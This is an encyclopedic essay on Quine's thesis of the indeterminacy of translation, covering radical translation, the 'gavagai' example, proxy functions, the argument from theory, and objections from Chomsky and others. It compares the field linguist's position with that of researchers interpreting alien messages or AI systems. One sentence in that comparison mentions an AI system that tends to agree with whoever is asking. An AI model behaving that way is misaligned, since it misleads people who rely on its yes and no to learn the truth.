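# Quine's indeterminacy of translation and the decoding of alien and artificial languages

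## The problem of translating a wholly unknown language

The indeterminacy of translation is the thesis that two complete translations of the same foreign language could both fit everything its speakers say or would be disposed to say, yet conflict with each other, with no fact to make either of them the right one. The American philosopher and logician Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000) set out the thesis in his book *Word and Object* (1960).

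Quine argued from a thought experiment he called radical translation, in which a linguist translates a language from scratch. Ordinary translators have help. Frisian and English share many words of common origin, and Hungarian and English, though unrelated, have a stock of accepted equivalents that developed through a shared culture. Quine's linguist studies a language no outsider has learned, with no dictionary, bilingual speaker or related language to consult. Quine admitted that nobody works in quite these conditions, since a linguist can nearly always recruit a chain of partial interpreters. The extreme case is useful because it shows how little evidence a translator has without such help.

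Extraterrestrial messages and AI systems both come close to Quine's extreme case, though he had neither in mind. AI systems do so at least when researchers want to know what their internal states represent, or whether they mean by their words what people mean by them.

### A guess, and then a way to ask

A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a tentative translation. She treats the utterance as a one-word sentence and has no view yet about what the word names.

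The linguist has to put sentences to the speakers herself and see how they respond, because listening for more remarks would not get her far. Suppose the language has three short sentences that really do translate as "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". People volunteer one remark at a time, so she would record three lists of occasions that never overlap. The lists would not show that the person who said the third sentence would also have agreed to the first. In *Pursuit of Truth*, a short book that restates the argument three decades on, Quine (1992) compared the gain from asking to the advantage that physicists, who can run experiments, have over astronomers, who can only observe.

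To ask questions, the linguist needs to recognize the words for yes and no, and she does not know those either. Gestures are a poor guide (Quine remarked that Turkish ones are nearly the reverse of American ones). If her questions keep getting one of two answers, "Evet" or "Yok", she can try to tell which means yes by repeating a speaker's own remark back to him. People mostly agree with what they have just said, so if he usually replies "Evet", it probably means yes. She can also answer other people's remarks with each word in turn and notice which one they take more calmly. Neither test is conclusive. If she has mixed up the two words, her later work will go badly, and she can come back and guess again.

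### Stimulus meaning

Once the linguist has identified a yes and a no in the language, she asks "Gavagai?" in front of a rabbit, an owl, a white dog, and an empty field. She includes the white dog to rule out "White" and "Animal". Her hypothesis is that the speaker will assent to "Gavagai?" in exactly the circumstances in which she would assent to "Rabbit?", and likewise for dissent.

Quine called what she is sampling "stimulus meaning." The stimulus meaning of a sentence, for a given speaker at a given time, consists of the circumstances that would prompt the speaker to assent to it and those that would prompt dissent. Both are needed because some circumstances, such as a bad glimpse of something moving, would prompt neither.

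A stimulation counts toward stimulus meaning only if it prompts the speaker's answer. On the day of a giraffe hunt, a speaker asked whether someone is away tracking a giraffe will say yes all day, whatever he happens to be looking at. Quine's definition excludes such cases by requiring a change of verdict. A stimulation σ belongs to the affirmative half of the stimulus meaning of a sentence S if there is another stimulation σ′ such that the speaker would dissent if given σ′ and asked S, and would then assent if given σ and asked S again. The negative half swaps the two verdicts. A stimulation here is a pattern of light reaching the eye over a short stretch of time, plus whatever reaches the other senses, with a blindfold before and after in the ideal experiment. Quine chose patterns of light rather than objects such as rabbits because a good fake rabbit would prompt the same yes as a real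 one, while a real one in bad light might not.

Two speakers' responses never match perfectly. Quine imagined a local fly that stays near rabbits and can be recognised from a distance. Speakers who know the fly will say yes to "Gavagai?" when they see it above a movement in the grass, but the linguist, who has never heard of it, would not say yes to "Rabbit?". Quine thought that no experiment could determine whether the fly is part of what "Gavagai" means or something the speakers happen to know about rabbits. The linguist therefore settles for a close match and attributes the remaining differences to interference. She also relies on her prior expectation that people who live among rabbits will have some short way of mentioning them. Quine conceded that in practice she would adopt "Rabbit" as the translation after a couple of trials.

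A deeper difficulty bothered Quine for decades. The linguist can match her stimulations with the speaker's only if they in some sense have the same ones, yet they share no nerve endings. The philosopher Donald Davidson, once Quine's student, suggested moving the stimulus outward, to the nearest common cause of both people's responses, such as the rabbit itself. Quine kept it at the sensory surface and stopped requiring stimulations to match across people. In his later account, the linguist uses what he called empathy: she imagines herself in the speaker's position and asks what she would say there. She no longer has to compare nerves, but she must be able to tell what the scene is like from the speaker's position, which is a lot to assume when the speaker is a creature with quite different senses.

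### Which sentences depend on the scene

"Gavagai" was a lucky start, since most of what people say has little to do with what is in front of them. Quine separated occasion sentences, which speakers accept or reject only when something present prompts them ("It hurts", "His face is dirty"), from standing sentences, for which they can repeat an old answer without new prompting ("Rabbits are animals"). The difference is one of degree, since a speaker has to check again about once a year for "The crocuses are out" and once a day for "*The Times* has come".

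Some sentences that depend on the occasion are still hard to translate, because assent to them also depends on what the speaker already knows. The sight of a face may prompt someone to assent to "Bachelor", but the assent draws on what that person has heard about the man, and a speaker with other friends will answer differently. "Red" is near the opposite end of the scale, since almost everyone who can see the thing gives the same verdict, and "Rabbit" comes a little below it. Observation sentences are those towards the "Red" end, which speakers accept or reject according to what is happening in front of them and on which witnesses agree at once. This agreement has to hold across the group. Quine noticed that "I just felt a nibble" meets the standard for each angler individually but not for the group, because other anglers nearby felt nothing.

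The linguist starts with observation sentences, much as a child does when learning a first language. They are also the only sentences whose stimulus meaning is close to what people ordinarily call meaning. The stimulus meaning of "Bachelor", for example, would be a collection of the faces of men the speaker knows to be unmarried.

### From sentences to words

The linguist can get somewhat further by questioning alone. She can identify some of the logical words by comparing speakers' verdicts on short sentences with their verdicts on the same sentences joined together or with a particle added. If adding a particle reliably turns yes into no and no into yes, it is a fair candidate for "not". She can also pick out sentences that speakers accept, or reject, whatever happens around them. And she can discover that one speaker always gives two occasion sentences the same verdict, which shows that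 the sentences are equivalent in use for that speaker but not what either means.

At this point the direct evidence runs out, and nearly all of the language is still untranslated. The linguist cuts the utterances she has recorded into short recurring pieces, treats the pieces as words, and pairs them with English words and constructions. Quine called these pairings analytical hypotheses. Some equate two expressions outright, some hold only in certain contexts, and some deal with grammar, such as the guess that a certain ending marks the plural. She chooses hypotheses that reproduce the translations she already has. With enough of them, she can translate any sentence built from the same pieces, including sentences nobody has yet spoken. Together they form a translation manual, a set of rules that assigns an English sentence to every sentence of the unknown language.

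Suppose that the syllables of "gavagai" recur in a long sentence that everyone in the village affirms at all times, and that a linguist's working dictionary translates the sentence as "All rabbits are men reincarnate". She might accept the translation and credit the villagers with a striking belief. Or she might decide that one of her word pairings is wrong and repair it, though this may complicate an entry elsewhere in the dictionary. Quine advised suspicion of translations that attribute strange beliefs to people, but he would tolerate one if avoiding it made the translation manual much more complicated. He held that no common scale exists for weighing strangeness of belief against complication in the grammar, so nobody could write down a procedure that defines correct translation.

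She tests the manual by using it. Smooth conversation and reactions she could have predicted count in its favour, and bewildered looks count against it. Staying for years and becoming bilingual would help her with "Bachelor" and every other occasion sentence, since she could consult her own verdicts in both languages. For standing sentences, she would still have to decide which English sentence goes with which foreign one, and in Quine's view she would be making the same kind of hypothesis without noticing.

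### Too little evidence, or nothing to be right about

So the manual goes well beyond the evidence for it. This can lead to two quite different claims, and much of the confusion about Quine comes from treating them as one.

Philosophers use the term "underdetermination" when the evidence fits more than one theory, though one of the theories may still be true. Suppose a driver returns to a parked car and finds a dent that could have been made by a runaway shopping trolley or the door of the next car. Without a camera or witness, the evidence may always fit both explanations, even though one of them, or some third explanation, is true.

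Suppose a building's floors have no numbers, and one tenant calls the street level 0 while another calls it 1. Each can direct visitors to the right door as long as nobody mixes the two schemes, even though the tenants disagree about which floor is number 3. The choice between the schemes is indeterminate because no fact about the building makes either one correct, so a survey would not show that either tenant is mistaken. Adding one converts the first scheme into the second, so the tenants clearly differ only in their labels. Quine had a stronger kind of indeterminacy in mind, in which rival translation manuals would give, for the same foreign sentence, English sentences that no English speaker would accept as equivalent.

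Quine accepted both the underdetermination of scientific theories and the indeterminacy of translation, but he distinguished between them. He thought that the evidence doesn't settle which theory of nature is true, and that we can reasonably suppose reality extends beyond what human instruments can detect. Translation, in his view, has an additional indeterminacy that would remain even if everyone settled on a single theory of nature, and that has nothing to do with hidden facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* likewise separates doubt about whether anyone can know what a speaker means from denial that there is one determinate meaning to know. Much of the dispute over Quine is about whether there is a single correct translation that we may be unable to identify, or no such translation at all.

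Quine distinguished indeterminacy in what words refer to from indeterminacy in how whole sentences are translated. The linguist's translation of "Gavagai" as a whole sentence is as secure as any conclusion drawn from samples. What the word "gavagai" refers to is less certain, because different readings of the words in a sentence can offset one another and leave the translation of the whole unchanged, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both equal 12. Quine called this inscrutability of reference, later preferring "indeterminacy of reference", and thought it was easy to show. The claim he called serious and controversial is that whole sentences can also have conflicting translations, with the differences offset elsewhere in the language. He found it ironic that "gavagai" became the emblem of the claim about sentences, since he had coined it to illustrate the one about words.

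### Three translators

Each step of the procedure uses something that the field linguist has and another translator may lack.

| | Field linguist | Receiver of an interstellar message | Researcher studying an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared surroundings** | Yes: both people see the rabbit | No common scene; at most the same laws of nature | Partly: text, and in some systems images or sensor data, which the researcher can choose |
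| **Ability to ask questions** | Yes, after working out yes and no | Hardly any: even from the nearest star an answer would take over eight years | Nearly unlimited, often with the option of restarting from the same state |
| **Access to the speaker's insides** | None | None | Every internal number, for someone who holds the system's files; what the numbers mean is the open question |
| **Likeness of the speaker to us** | Same species, similar senses and needs | Unknown | Human writing as training material, but no human body or childhood |

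The receiver of a message cannot get far with this procedure. If she cannot ask the sender about a sentence, she gets no assent or dissent, and so has no stimulus meanings to match. The message would already have to contain substitutes for the shared stimulus (the rabbit) and the sign of assent ("Evet").

A chat system answers in fluent English, which hardly looks like an unknown language. For an AI researcher, the nearest thing to one is the numbers the system computes on the way to an answer. The system is easier to question than a villager in one respect. Quine's definition needs the same speaker to answer twice, and a person may remember the first question, but a researcher can often restart a model and ask as though for the first time. The answers must still be interpreted carefully, because training affects when a system says yes, and a system that tends to agree with whoever is asking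 would spoil the tests for "Evet".

Access to the speaker's internal workings is the only row in which the field linguist has nothing. Quine wrote that looking deep into the speaker's head would be inappropriate even if it were feasible, because he was after the usage that a community teaches its members, and each member's nerves may carry that usage differently. He called people who share a language "dissimilar machines similarly programmed". He could ignore the differences between the machines because his translator presumes, until there is evidence against it, that the speakers' minds are much like her own. That is a safe assumption about a villager. A model trained on human writing has had some of the same programming, but nobody knows whether an extraterrestrial sender has had any.

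## Quine's position: no fact decides between rival translations

The linguist relies on her likeness to the villagers as soon as she writes a dictionary entry for "gavagai". She has good evidence about the one-word sentence, since speakers accept "Gavagai" when she would accept "Rabbit". But an entry for the word must also specify which things the word is true of. Quine argued that neither the villagers' behaviour nor any other fact settles this.

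### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) considered several things that "gavagai" might be true of. Rabbits are the obvious candidates, but the word might instead be true of undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear or a foot still on the animal, or of rabbit stages, the brief slices of time that make up a rabbit's life. "Gavagai" might also not be a general term. It could name all the world's rabbits taken together as one scattered object, as "Indonesia" names a country of scattered islands, or it could name the abstract quality of rabbithood.

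The villagers' verdicts fit all of these readings. Some of a rabbit's parts and its present stage are in view whenever the rabbit is, so a villager will say yes to "Gavagai?" on the same occasions whichever reading the linguist adopts. Pointing doesn't help her choose, because when she points at a rabbit, she also points at a part of it, a stage of it, a piece of the world's total rabbit, and a place where rabbithood appears.

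She might hope to do better by asking about sameness. Suppose she points to a rabbit's ear with one hand and its foot with the other and asks, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" The ear and the foot are different parts of one rabbit, so a yes seems to exclude rabbit parts. To exclude stages, she can point to the rabbit, wait a minute, then point again and repeat the question.

The trouble is that she has to ask in the villagers' language, so she must already have decided which of their expressions means "is the same as". She could have translated that expression differently. If she takes it to mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", then a yes about the ear and the foot is exactly what she should expect from someone who uses "gavagai" for rabbit parts. Each reading of "gavagai" has a partner of this kind:

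| "Gavagai" is true of | The "same" expression means | Ear and foot of one rabbit | One rabbit, a minute apart | Two different rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | "is the same as" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Undetached rabbit parts | "belongs to the same rabbit as" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rabbit stages | "is a stage of the same rabbit as" | Yes | Yes | No |

Counting leads to the same result, because the linguist can adjust her translations of plurals and numerals too. If she takes gavagais to be rabbit parts, she can translate the villagers' "two gavagais" as "parts of two different rabbits". English speakers keep track of objects with devices such as plurals, articles, pronouns, "is" and "same", and Quine argued that the linguist has to translate these devices together. She can then ask the villagers whether gavagais are rabbits or stages, but the answer will depend on translation choices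 she could have made differently.

Readers proposed cleverer tests, some of which involved screens. Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, replied that the best anyone could hope for from such a test was a hint about which translations of "same", the plurals and the rest would work out most naturally. (Gareth Evans was among the philosophers who thought that better questions could achieve more.)

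In practice the linguist will write "rabbit", and Quine thought she should. In his 1968 lecture "Ontological Relativity", he described the maxim behind her choice, which is that a short expression probably refers to something that lasts, is fairly uniform, and moves as a whole against a contrasting background. The essay *Quine's indeterminacies* reproduces the passage, in which he calls the maxim "a very sensible imposition" and says he would recommend no other. But he insisted that it was an imposition, one the linguist brings with her and uses to settle something that the villagers' behaviour leaves open.

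### Five oxen

Quine also had an example from a real language, which matters because rabbit stages can seem like something only a philosopher would think of. Japanese speakers count using small words called classifiers, with one for animals, another for long thin things such as pencils, and so on. A Japanese phrase for "five oxen" consists, in effect, of a numeral, the animal classifier, and a word that corresponds in some way to "ox".

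A translator can attach the classifier to the numeral, forming a version of "five" used for counting animals. The remaining word then means "ox" and is true of each individual ox. Or she can attach the classifier to the noun, which then works like "cattle" in "five head of cattle", with the classifier serving as "head of". On this reading, the noun stands for cattle in bulk, as "wood" stands for wood, and picks out single animals only when combined with the classifier.

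The two analyses disagree about what the noun refers to, but a farmer who orders five oxen will receive the same animals on either. Quine thought one analysis made for smoother English and the other for a better feel for the Japanese idiom. He wrote that there is "no question of right and wrong" between them, a line that *Quine's indeterminacies* also quotes. A grammarian might find that one gives a tidier account of the rest of Japanese, but Quine would treat that as a reason for using it and deny that it showed what the noun refers to.

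### Proxy functions

The classifiers affect only some Japanese nouns. Quine also had a general method for changing what every word in a language stands for without changing whether any sentence is true or false. It uses a proxy function, a rule that assigns each object another object as its proxy and never assigns two objects the same proxy. The translator reinterprets all the words at once, so that a name stands for the proxy of whatever it used to stand for, and a predicate applies to the proxies of the things it used to apply to.

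Suppose, for example, that a world contains only three objects: two dogs, *a* and *b*, and a cat, *c*. Its language has the name "Rex", the predicate "barks" and the relation word "chases". "Rex" refers to *a*. Both dogs bark, *a* chases *b*, and *b* chases *c*. Let the proxy of *a* be *b*, the proxy of *b* be *c*, and the proxy of *c* be *a*.

| Expression | Original interpretation | After the swap |
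|---|---|---|
| "Rex" stands for | *a* | *b* |
| "barks" applies to | *a*, *b* | *b*, *c* |
| "chases" holds for the pairs | (*a*, *b*), (*b*, *c*) | (*b*, *c*), (*c*, *a*) |

The swap has changed every entry. "Barks" now applies to the cat and no longer applies to *a*. Here is what happens to some sentences:

| Sentence | Original interpretation | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Rex barks | True: *a* is on the list for "barks" | True: *b* is on the list |
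| Rex chases Rex | False: (*a*, *a*) is not a listed pair | False: (*b*, *b*) is not a listed pair |
| Everything barks | False: *c* is missing | False: *a* is missing |
| Everything chases something | False: *c* comes first in no pair | False: *a* comes first in no pair |
| Rex chases something that barks | True: (*a*, *b*), and *b* barks | True: (*b*, *c*), and "barks" applies to *c* |
| Something that barks chases something that does not | True: (*b*, *c*) | True: (*c*, *a*) |

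The language has infinitely many sentences, so nobody could check each one this way, but a general argument covers them all. If *f*(*x*) is the proxy of *x*, then "barks" applied to *x* before the swap exactly when it applies to *f*(*x*) afterwards, and "chases" held between *x* and *y* before the swap exactly when it holds between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) afterwards. Sentences built with "not", "and" or "or" keep their truth values, because those depend only on the truth values of their parts. Sentences with "everything" and "something" keep theirs too, because each object is the proxy of exactly one object, so going through all the proxies covers all the objects. Two objects cannot share a proxy, because if *b* and *c* did, "barks" would have to be true of that proxy on account of the dog and false of it on account of the cat.

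A translator cares about what speakers would say in other circumstances as well as what is true now. Suppose *a* falls silent while *b* goes on barking. "Rex barks" is now false on the original interpretation, but after the swap it would still be true if "barks" simply meant "is *b* or *c*". The translator should instead read "barks" as "is the proxy of something that barks". Only *c*, the proxy of *b*, then qualifies, and Rex is *b*, so the sentence is false on both interpretations. With this reading, a speaker's yes or no fits both interpretations in any circumstances.

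Real languages are much larger, but the same method applies to any sentences built from names, predicates and these logical words. The lecture notes *Ontological relativity II* (2019) use a more extreme proxy, replacing each object with the rest of the universe. "Harry" then stands for everything except Harry, and "is tall" applies to whatever is left of the universe when a tall thing is removed, so "Harry is tall" remains true. Quine agreed that nobody would want to interpret a speaker this way, but he denied that any fact about the speaker made the interpretation wrong. David Lewis later answered that some things are by nature better candidates for a word's reference than others.

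In Quine's account, the references of a speaker's words can be swapped in this way because language connects with the world through whole sentences. Quine held that a child first learns an observation sentence as a unit, by associating it with a range of stimulation, and that the words in it are at that stage only syllables. A proxy function doesn't change the connection between the sentence and the stimulation, so it can't establish anything about the translation of whole sentences. The linguist who matched "Gavagai" with "Rabbit" still matches them after the swap, so proxy functions support only the inscrutability of reference.

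### The argument from theory

Quine's argument for his thesis begins with physics. Many readers hoped to refute the thesis by solving the "gavagai" example, but Quine wrote in 1970 that its real ground was "very different, broader and deeper".

Any physical theory goes beyond the observations that people have made so far, and a later observation may conflict with it. Quine made the stronger claim that two physical theories could contradict each other and still agree with every truth about what is observable, anywhere in space and at any time, past or future. He meant every true sentence that can be formed by attaching a place and date to an observation sentence, such as "It's raining", whether or not anyone was there to look.

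Newton's physics is a simple example. Newton believed in absolute space, in which everything is either at rest or in motion. His laws predict the same observations whether the solar system as a whole is at rest in absolute space or drifting through it at a steady ten kilometres a second. Let theory A be Newton's laws plus the claim that the solar system is at rest, and theory B the same laws plus the claim that it is drifting. A and B contradict each other, but no observation could support one over the other.

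Suppose a linguist wants to translate the theories of a foreign physicist whose language she doesn't know at all. She matches his observation sentences with her own in the usual way. For his theoretical sentences she needs analytical hypotheses, which are ultimately justified by yielding the right observation sentences. But if A and B both fit all possible observations, getting the observation sentences right won't determine which theory he holds. She can believe A herself and still translate him as believing either A or B.

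Quine considered three possible outcomes. The foreigner's sentences might have shorter and more direct translations into B, say, than into A, and then she could choose B for its simplicity. Both might need such tortuous rules of translation that she would credit him with some false theory instead, or an obscure one, or no coherent physics at all. Quine wanted the third case, in which A and B fit the foreigner about equally well, each awkward at different points. New experiments would not help her choose then, because A and B predict the same results. Asking theoretical questions would not help either, because she would have to put them in the foreigner's language, where both question and answer could be read either way, so she would end up with whichever translation she happened to think of first.

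The Newtonian example doesn't quite supply such a case. To read the foreigner as holding B, the linguist would have to translate his short word for "at rest" as "drifting at ten kilometres a second in such and such a direction", so simplicity would favour A. She could also convert one theory into the other by adding the same velocity to everything, which makes the disagreement look merely verbal. Quine needed a pair of theories whose translations were closer in simplicity and which were harder to convert into each other, and he asked his readers to imagine one.

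If there are such pairs, why should the linguist conclude that there is no fact about what the foreigner believes? She might simply be unable to discover it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Quine's answer with two translators who both accept A as the truth about the world. One of them translates the foreigner as believing A, and the other translates him as believing B. They agree about every physical fact, including everything that goes on in his brain, and they still disagree about the translation. Quine held that nothing happens in the world without some physical change, and that physical facts either fix the facts about a subject or leave it with none. So he concluded that the two translators have no fact to disagree about. (Noam Chomsky thought that this was just the ordinary uncertainty of science over again.)

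Quine didn't expect brain science to help. He was willing to suppose that every genuinely distinct mental state has its own physical mechanism, but not that every distinction people can phrase in everyday talk about beliefs is genuine. He doubted that "Does he really believe A, or B?" was a significant question in the case he had described.

How much indeterminacy of translation a reader has to accept depends on how much of physics she thinks evidence can't settle. If she thinks this is true only of the most speculative theories, she has to accept indeterminacy only when translating those. Quine thought evidence also can't settle claims about the ordinary properties of ordinary bodies, and that the translation of those claims is therefore indeterminate too. He called this way of arguing "pressing from above".

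Pressing from below means starting with the inscrutability of reference and trying to extend the indeterminacy to whole sentences. Quine mentioned an example about numbers from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Mathematicians can define the whole numbers as sets in more than one way. John von Neumann's definition makes each number the set of all smaller numbers, so that 5 is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}. Ernst Zermelo's makes each number the set whose only member is the number before it, so that 5 is {4}. Both definitions give the same ordinary arithmetic, but "3 is a member of 5" is true on von Neumann's and false on Zermelo's. The choice of what number words stand for therefore changes the truth value of a whole sentence. A proxy function never does this, because a translator who uses one would also adjust "is a member of". Harman recognised a weakness in the example, since nobody outside set theory says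 that 3 is a member of 5, and the sentence is nonsense until someone has chosen a definition.

The argument from theory also has difficulties. In 1970 Quine assumed that theories which fit all the same observations could contradict each other. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later almost gave up this assumption and counted such theories as compatible, though still as rivals if nobody could reduce one to the other term by term and sentence by sentence. On that view, two translations of the foreigner's theory might both be true, and they would conflict only in not being equivalent.

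Robert Kirk raises a more basic objection, which the encyclopedia also reports. Quine moves from the claim that matching observation sentences doesn't settle the translation to the claim that nothing does, and that step is valid only if no facts besides those about stimulus meaning bear on translation. If that is so, indeterminacy already follows and the comparison with physics is unnecessary. If other facts do bear on translation, the comparison isn't enough to establish indeterminacy. Kirk's dilemma suggests that Quine's argument depends mostly on what he was prepared to count as a fact about meaning.

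### The premise about behaviour

Quine was open about this premise in *Word and Object*, which begins with the remark that language is a social art, acquired from cues that others can observe. He inferred that we can justify comparing meanings only in terms of people's dispositions to respond openly to stimulations that others can observe. After more than twenty-five years of criticism and some misunderstanding, Quine (1987) maintained in *Indeterminacy of Translation Again* that linguistic meaning contains nothing beyond what an observer could gather from overt behaviour in observable circumstances.

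Quine's reason was how people learn to speak. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *Gavagai and TZQQA*, he wrote that a psychologist may choose whether to be a behaviourist, but "in linguistics one has no choice". Children learn by observing what other people say and when, and other people observe the children and correct them. If some aspect of meaning made no difference to what anyone would say or do, children could not learn it from their parents, who would be unable to notice mistakes.

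This is a good argument that behaviour is all the evidence a child gets from other people, but a weaker one that meaning consists only of behaviour. A child born inclined to understand words in one way rather than another might learn from behaviour alone and still have something definite in mind that her behaviour doesn't reveal.

Quine called the opposing view a myth and compared it to a museum in which meanings are the exhibits and words are their labels. Changing languages only changes the labels. On this view, two translation manuals could both fit everything speakers would ever say, and one could still be wrong because it put a label on the wrong exhibit. Quine held in 1968 that whether two expressions are alike in meaning has no answer, "known or unknown", except so far as people's speech dispositions settle it. These dispositions include what people would say in situations that never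 arise, so his claim does not depend on linguists lacking time or informants.

Quine thought that even someone who grew up with both languages could not settle which translation is correct. He was willing to grant that a sentence and its translation correspond to the same state of the bilingual's nerves, but he thought this would mean only that the bilingual has a private scheme of translation stored in the nervous system. Another bilingual might speak each language in exactly the same way but translate between them by a conflicting scheme.

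The same reasoning applies to people who share a language. Quine first stated his thesis in *Word and Object* without mentioning foreigners. He claimed that someone could match the sentences of a speaker's language with one another in a way that preserved all the speaker's dispositions, even though countless sentences were matched with ones in no way equivalent to them. English speakers normally take a neighbour's "rabbit" to mean rabbit because the policy works so well. A perverse and ingenious listener could abandon it, credit the neighbour with unheard-of opinions, and still account for everything the neighbour would say. John Searle thought this consequence refuted the premise, since people know what they themselves mean.

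Decock (2010) reports in *Quine's Antimentalism in Linguistics* that many philosophers complain that the thought experiment depends on an obsolete behaviourism. Quine agreed with critics that indeterminacy followed from his behaviourism, but denied that this reduced his behaviourism to absurdity.

Quine also argued from evidence, without mentioning behaviour. Brahm's *On Katz and Indeterminacy of Translation* takes this argument from Quine's essay "Epistemology Naturalized", following a summary by Edward Becker. One premise, from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, is that the meaning of a sentence consists in the experiences that would count for or against it. The other, from the French physicist Pierre Duhem, is that theoretical sentences can't be tested one at a time, because a scientist whose prediction fails can always keep any particular sentence by changing others. It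 follows that no experiences count for or against a single theoretical sentence by itself, so it has no meaning of its own for a translation to preserve. A translator can be right or wrong only about the theory as a whole. The argument seems valid, but it requires a verificationist account of meaning, which most philosophers have given up.

### What Quine did not claim

Quine thought that people could carry out a complete radical translation, and that their guesses about words and grammar would not be arbitrary. He denied only that a successful translation had to be the only correct one. Readers can easily mistake his argument for a proof that translation is impossible. Even Brahm, who defends him, writes at one point as though radical translation would be impossible if Quine were right.

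Quine still held that some translations are wrong. A manual has to fit what the linguist has learned by questioning speakers, and she can be mistaken about whether "Gavagai" corresponds to "Rabbit". She also has to state the whole manual as a manageable set of rules for a limited stock of words, so she can't pair sentences however she likes.

Quine held that some differences between languages can be observed directly. He mentioned a report that certain islanders call pelicans their half-brothers. The islanders have a short sentence that they accept when either a half-brother or a pelican is present, and presumably no equally short one for half-brothers alone. English has a short sentence for half-brothers alone, but no equally short one that covers both. A linguist can discover this difference by asking speakers, before she has any theory about the words.

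Translators have more freedom as sentences get further from observation. Quine's example at the far end was "Neutrinos lack mass", which physicists have since found to be false. Anyone who tried to put it into the villagers' language would have to invent words or stretch old ones, and would probably explain that the villagers lacked the concepts and didn't know enough physics. Quine accepted this explanation, except for its suggestion that the sentence has a meaning independent of all languages, which the villagers could not yet express.

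Quine meant that rival translation manuals can really conflict. For some sentences, one manual might even give a true English sentence and the other a false one, provided that no stimulation would incline anyone to accept either. He distinguished this thesis from the platitude that a translator can choose between paraphrases, and from the unsurprising claim that two grammarians can divide up the same language differently and arrive at the same translations.

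### The missing rival manual

If every language allows rival translation manuals, someone should be able to produce two for at least one language, but nobody has done so for a real language. *Indeterminacy and Translatability* (Yancey, 2000) discusses a related objection from the philosopher Dorit Bar-On, who wrote that working translators would be very surprised to hear that there are too many perfect translation schemes between any two languages. Yancey replies that "perfect" is the wrong word, since Quine denied that any scheme was perfect. That is fair, but it doesn't refute Bar-On's observation. Translators often struggle to find one version that satisfies them, and they don't report having a complete and equally good alternative that conflicts with it.

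Quine expected readers to ask for an example of rival translations, and he explained why he couldn't give one. Scholars know each language through a single system of translation, which tradition has handed down or a linguist has painstakingly worked out. To construct a rival, someone would have to do the entire job again without the usual help from interpreters. Quine also thought an example was unnecessary. A linguist can translate only a few sentences directly from observation, and a reader who considers how much she has to build on them should see that she could have built a different translation.

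He also gave reasons why translators would fail to notice that they could have translated differently. They follow unstated rules, such as preferring short words for whole animals and longer expressions for their parts, and may mistake these rules for facts about the speakers. A few early decisions about how to translate "same" and plurals let them ask many further questions, and they forget that the answers depend on those decisions. Where no evidence could count against a translation, Quine wrote, "mishap is impossible", so translators can mistake the absence of trouble for a sign that they have translated well.

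All this would explain why no one has found a rival manual even if such manuals are possible, so the lack of one doesn't settle whether they are. A rival manual has to agree with every disposition of every speaker, and changing the translation of one theoretical sentence may force changes to others, some of which have links to observation. It may always be possible to make the necessary adjustments, as it is with a proxy function, or it may not. Quine gave a rule for adjusting reference that anyone can check by hand, but he gave no such rule for sentences.

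Jerrold Katz, another critic whom Yancey discusses, thought that the burden of proof lay with Quine because his view goes against common sense. Katz conceded Quine's conclusion for radical translation but denied that ordinary translators were in the same position. They can ask native bilinguals, for example, whether two sentences mean the same or whether a sentence is ambiguous, and where there are no bilinguals, people can raise some. One reply, based on Quine's remarks about private schemes of translation, is that the bilinguals' judgements might agree without there being any further fact for them to be right about. Yancey adds that no one can raise a native speaker of a dead language, and that it might be just as impossible to raise one in a non-human community that communicated by varying the frequency of a microwave beam.

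Quine was modest about how much he had shown. In the 1970 paper, he wrote that he had never meant "gavagai" as a proof, and had used it to help readers imagine how indeterminacy could arise in fieldwork. He did intend the argument from theory to support indeterminacy, but he addressed it only to readers who already agreed that physical theories could conflict while fitting all possible observations. He declined to speculate about how much more could be proved by pressing from above or from below, and left that question to his readers.

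## The reply that translation is only as uncertain as any science

The linguist Noam Chomsky agreed that evidence never settles which physical theory is true, and he thought this counted against Quine. Physicists choose the best theory they have and hold it tentatively, but they don't conclude that there is no fact about which theory is true. Chomsky saw no reason for linguists to do otherwise.

Chomsky (1969), in *Quine's Empirical Assumptions*, also objected to the way Quine divides the linguist's work. Quine treats the matching of "Gavagai" with "Rabbit" as ordinary induction from samples, and the later guesses about words and grammar as more doubtful. But the linguist doesn't observe the speaker's dispositions. She hears a few answers and infers what the speaker would say on countless other occasions, so her inventory of dispositions is already a theory. A grammar is another theory that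 rests on evidence, and Chomsky thought it much the more interesting of the two. In a passage Quine quotes, Chomsky complained that Quine for some reason does not permit linguists a "tentative theory".

Answering an earlier printing of the essay, Quine (1968), in *Replies*, accepted most of the comparison. A physicist who answers a theoretical question relies on the theory she has adopted, though some unknown rival would have fitted all possible data as well. A linguist who reports what a villager said relies on her translation manual in the same way. The difference, for Quine, is that physicists have no firmer body of knowledge against which to check their theory, so they can only take the best one as the truth about the world. Linguists can consult the rest of nature. Quine asked his readers to accept current physics wholeheartedly, electrons and curved space-time included, and then to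 add every other truth about nature, known or unknown, past or future. Even then, he claimed, the translation would remain open. He called the indeterminacy of translation "parallel but additional" to the uncertainty of physics, and wrote that Chomsky had missed this point. (Martin and Smith (1974), in *On the Nature and Relevance of Indeterminacy*, joked that the strongest case for indeterminacy might be the number of interpretations of Quine.)

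### Does Quine have an argument for the extra step?

Temperature is a useful comparison. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it meets Quine's standard for a genuine fact because the average energy of the molecules' motion determines it. Two people who lived before anyone connected heat with motion could agree about the motion of every particle in two baths and still disagree about which bath is hotter. They would be wrong to conclude that there is no fact about which is hotter, because they just don't know which facts about particles temperature depends on.

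Quine's two translators might be in the same position. They agree about every cell in the foreign physicist's brain and everything that has ever happened to him, but disagree about whether he believes theory A or theory B. Perhaps one of the facts they agree about makes A the right answer, and nobody has yet worked out which fact it is. To rule this out, Quine has to show that no physical fact could make one answer right.

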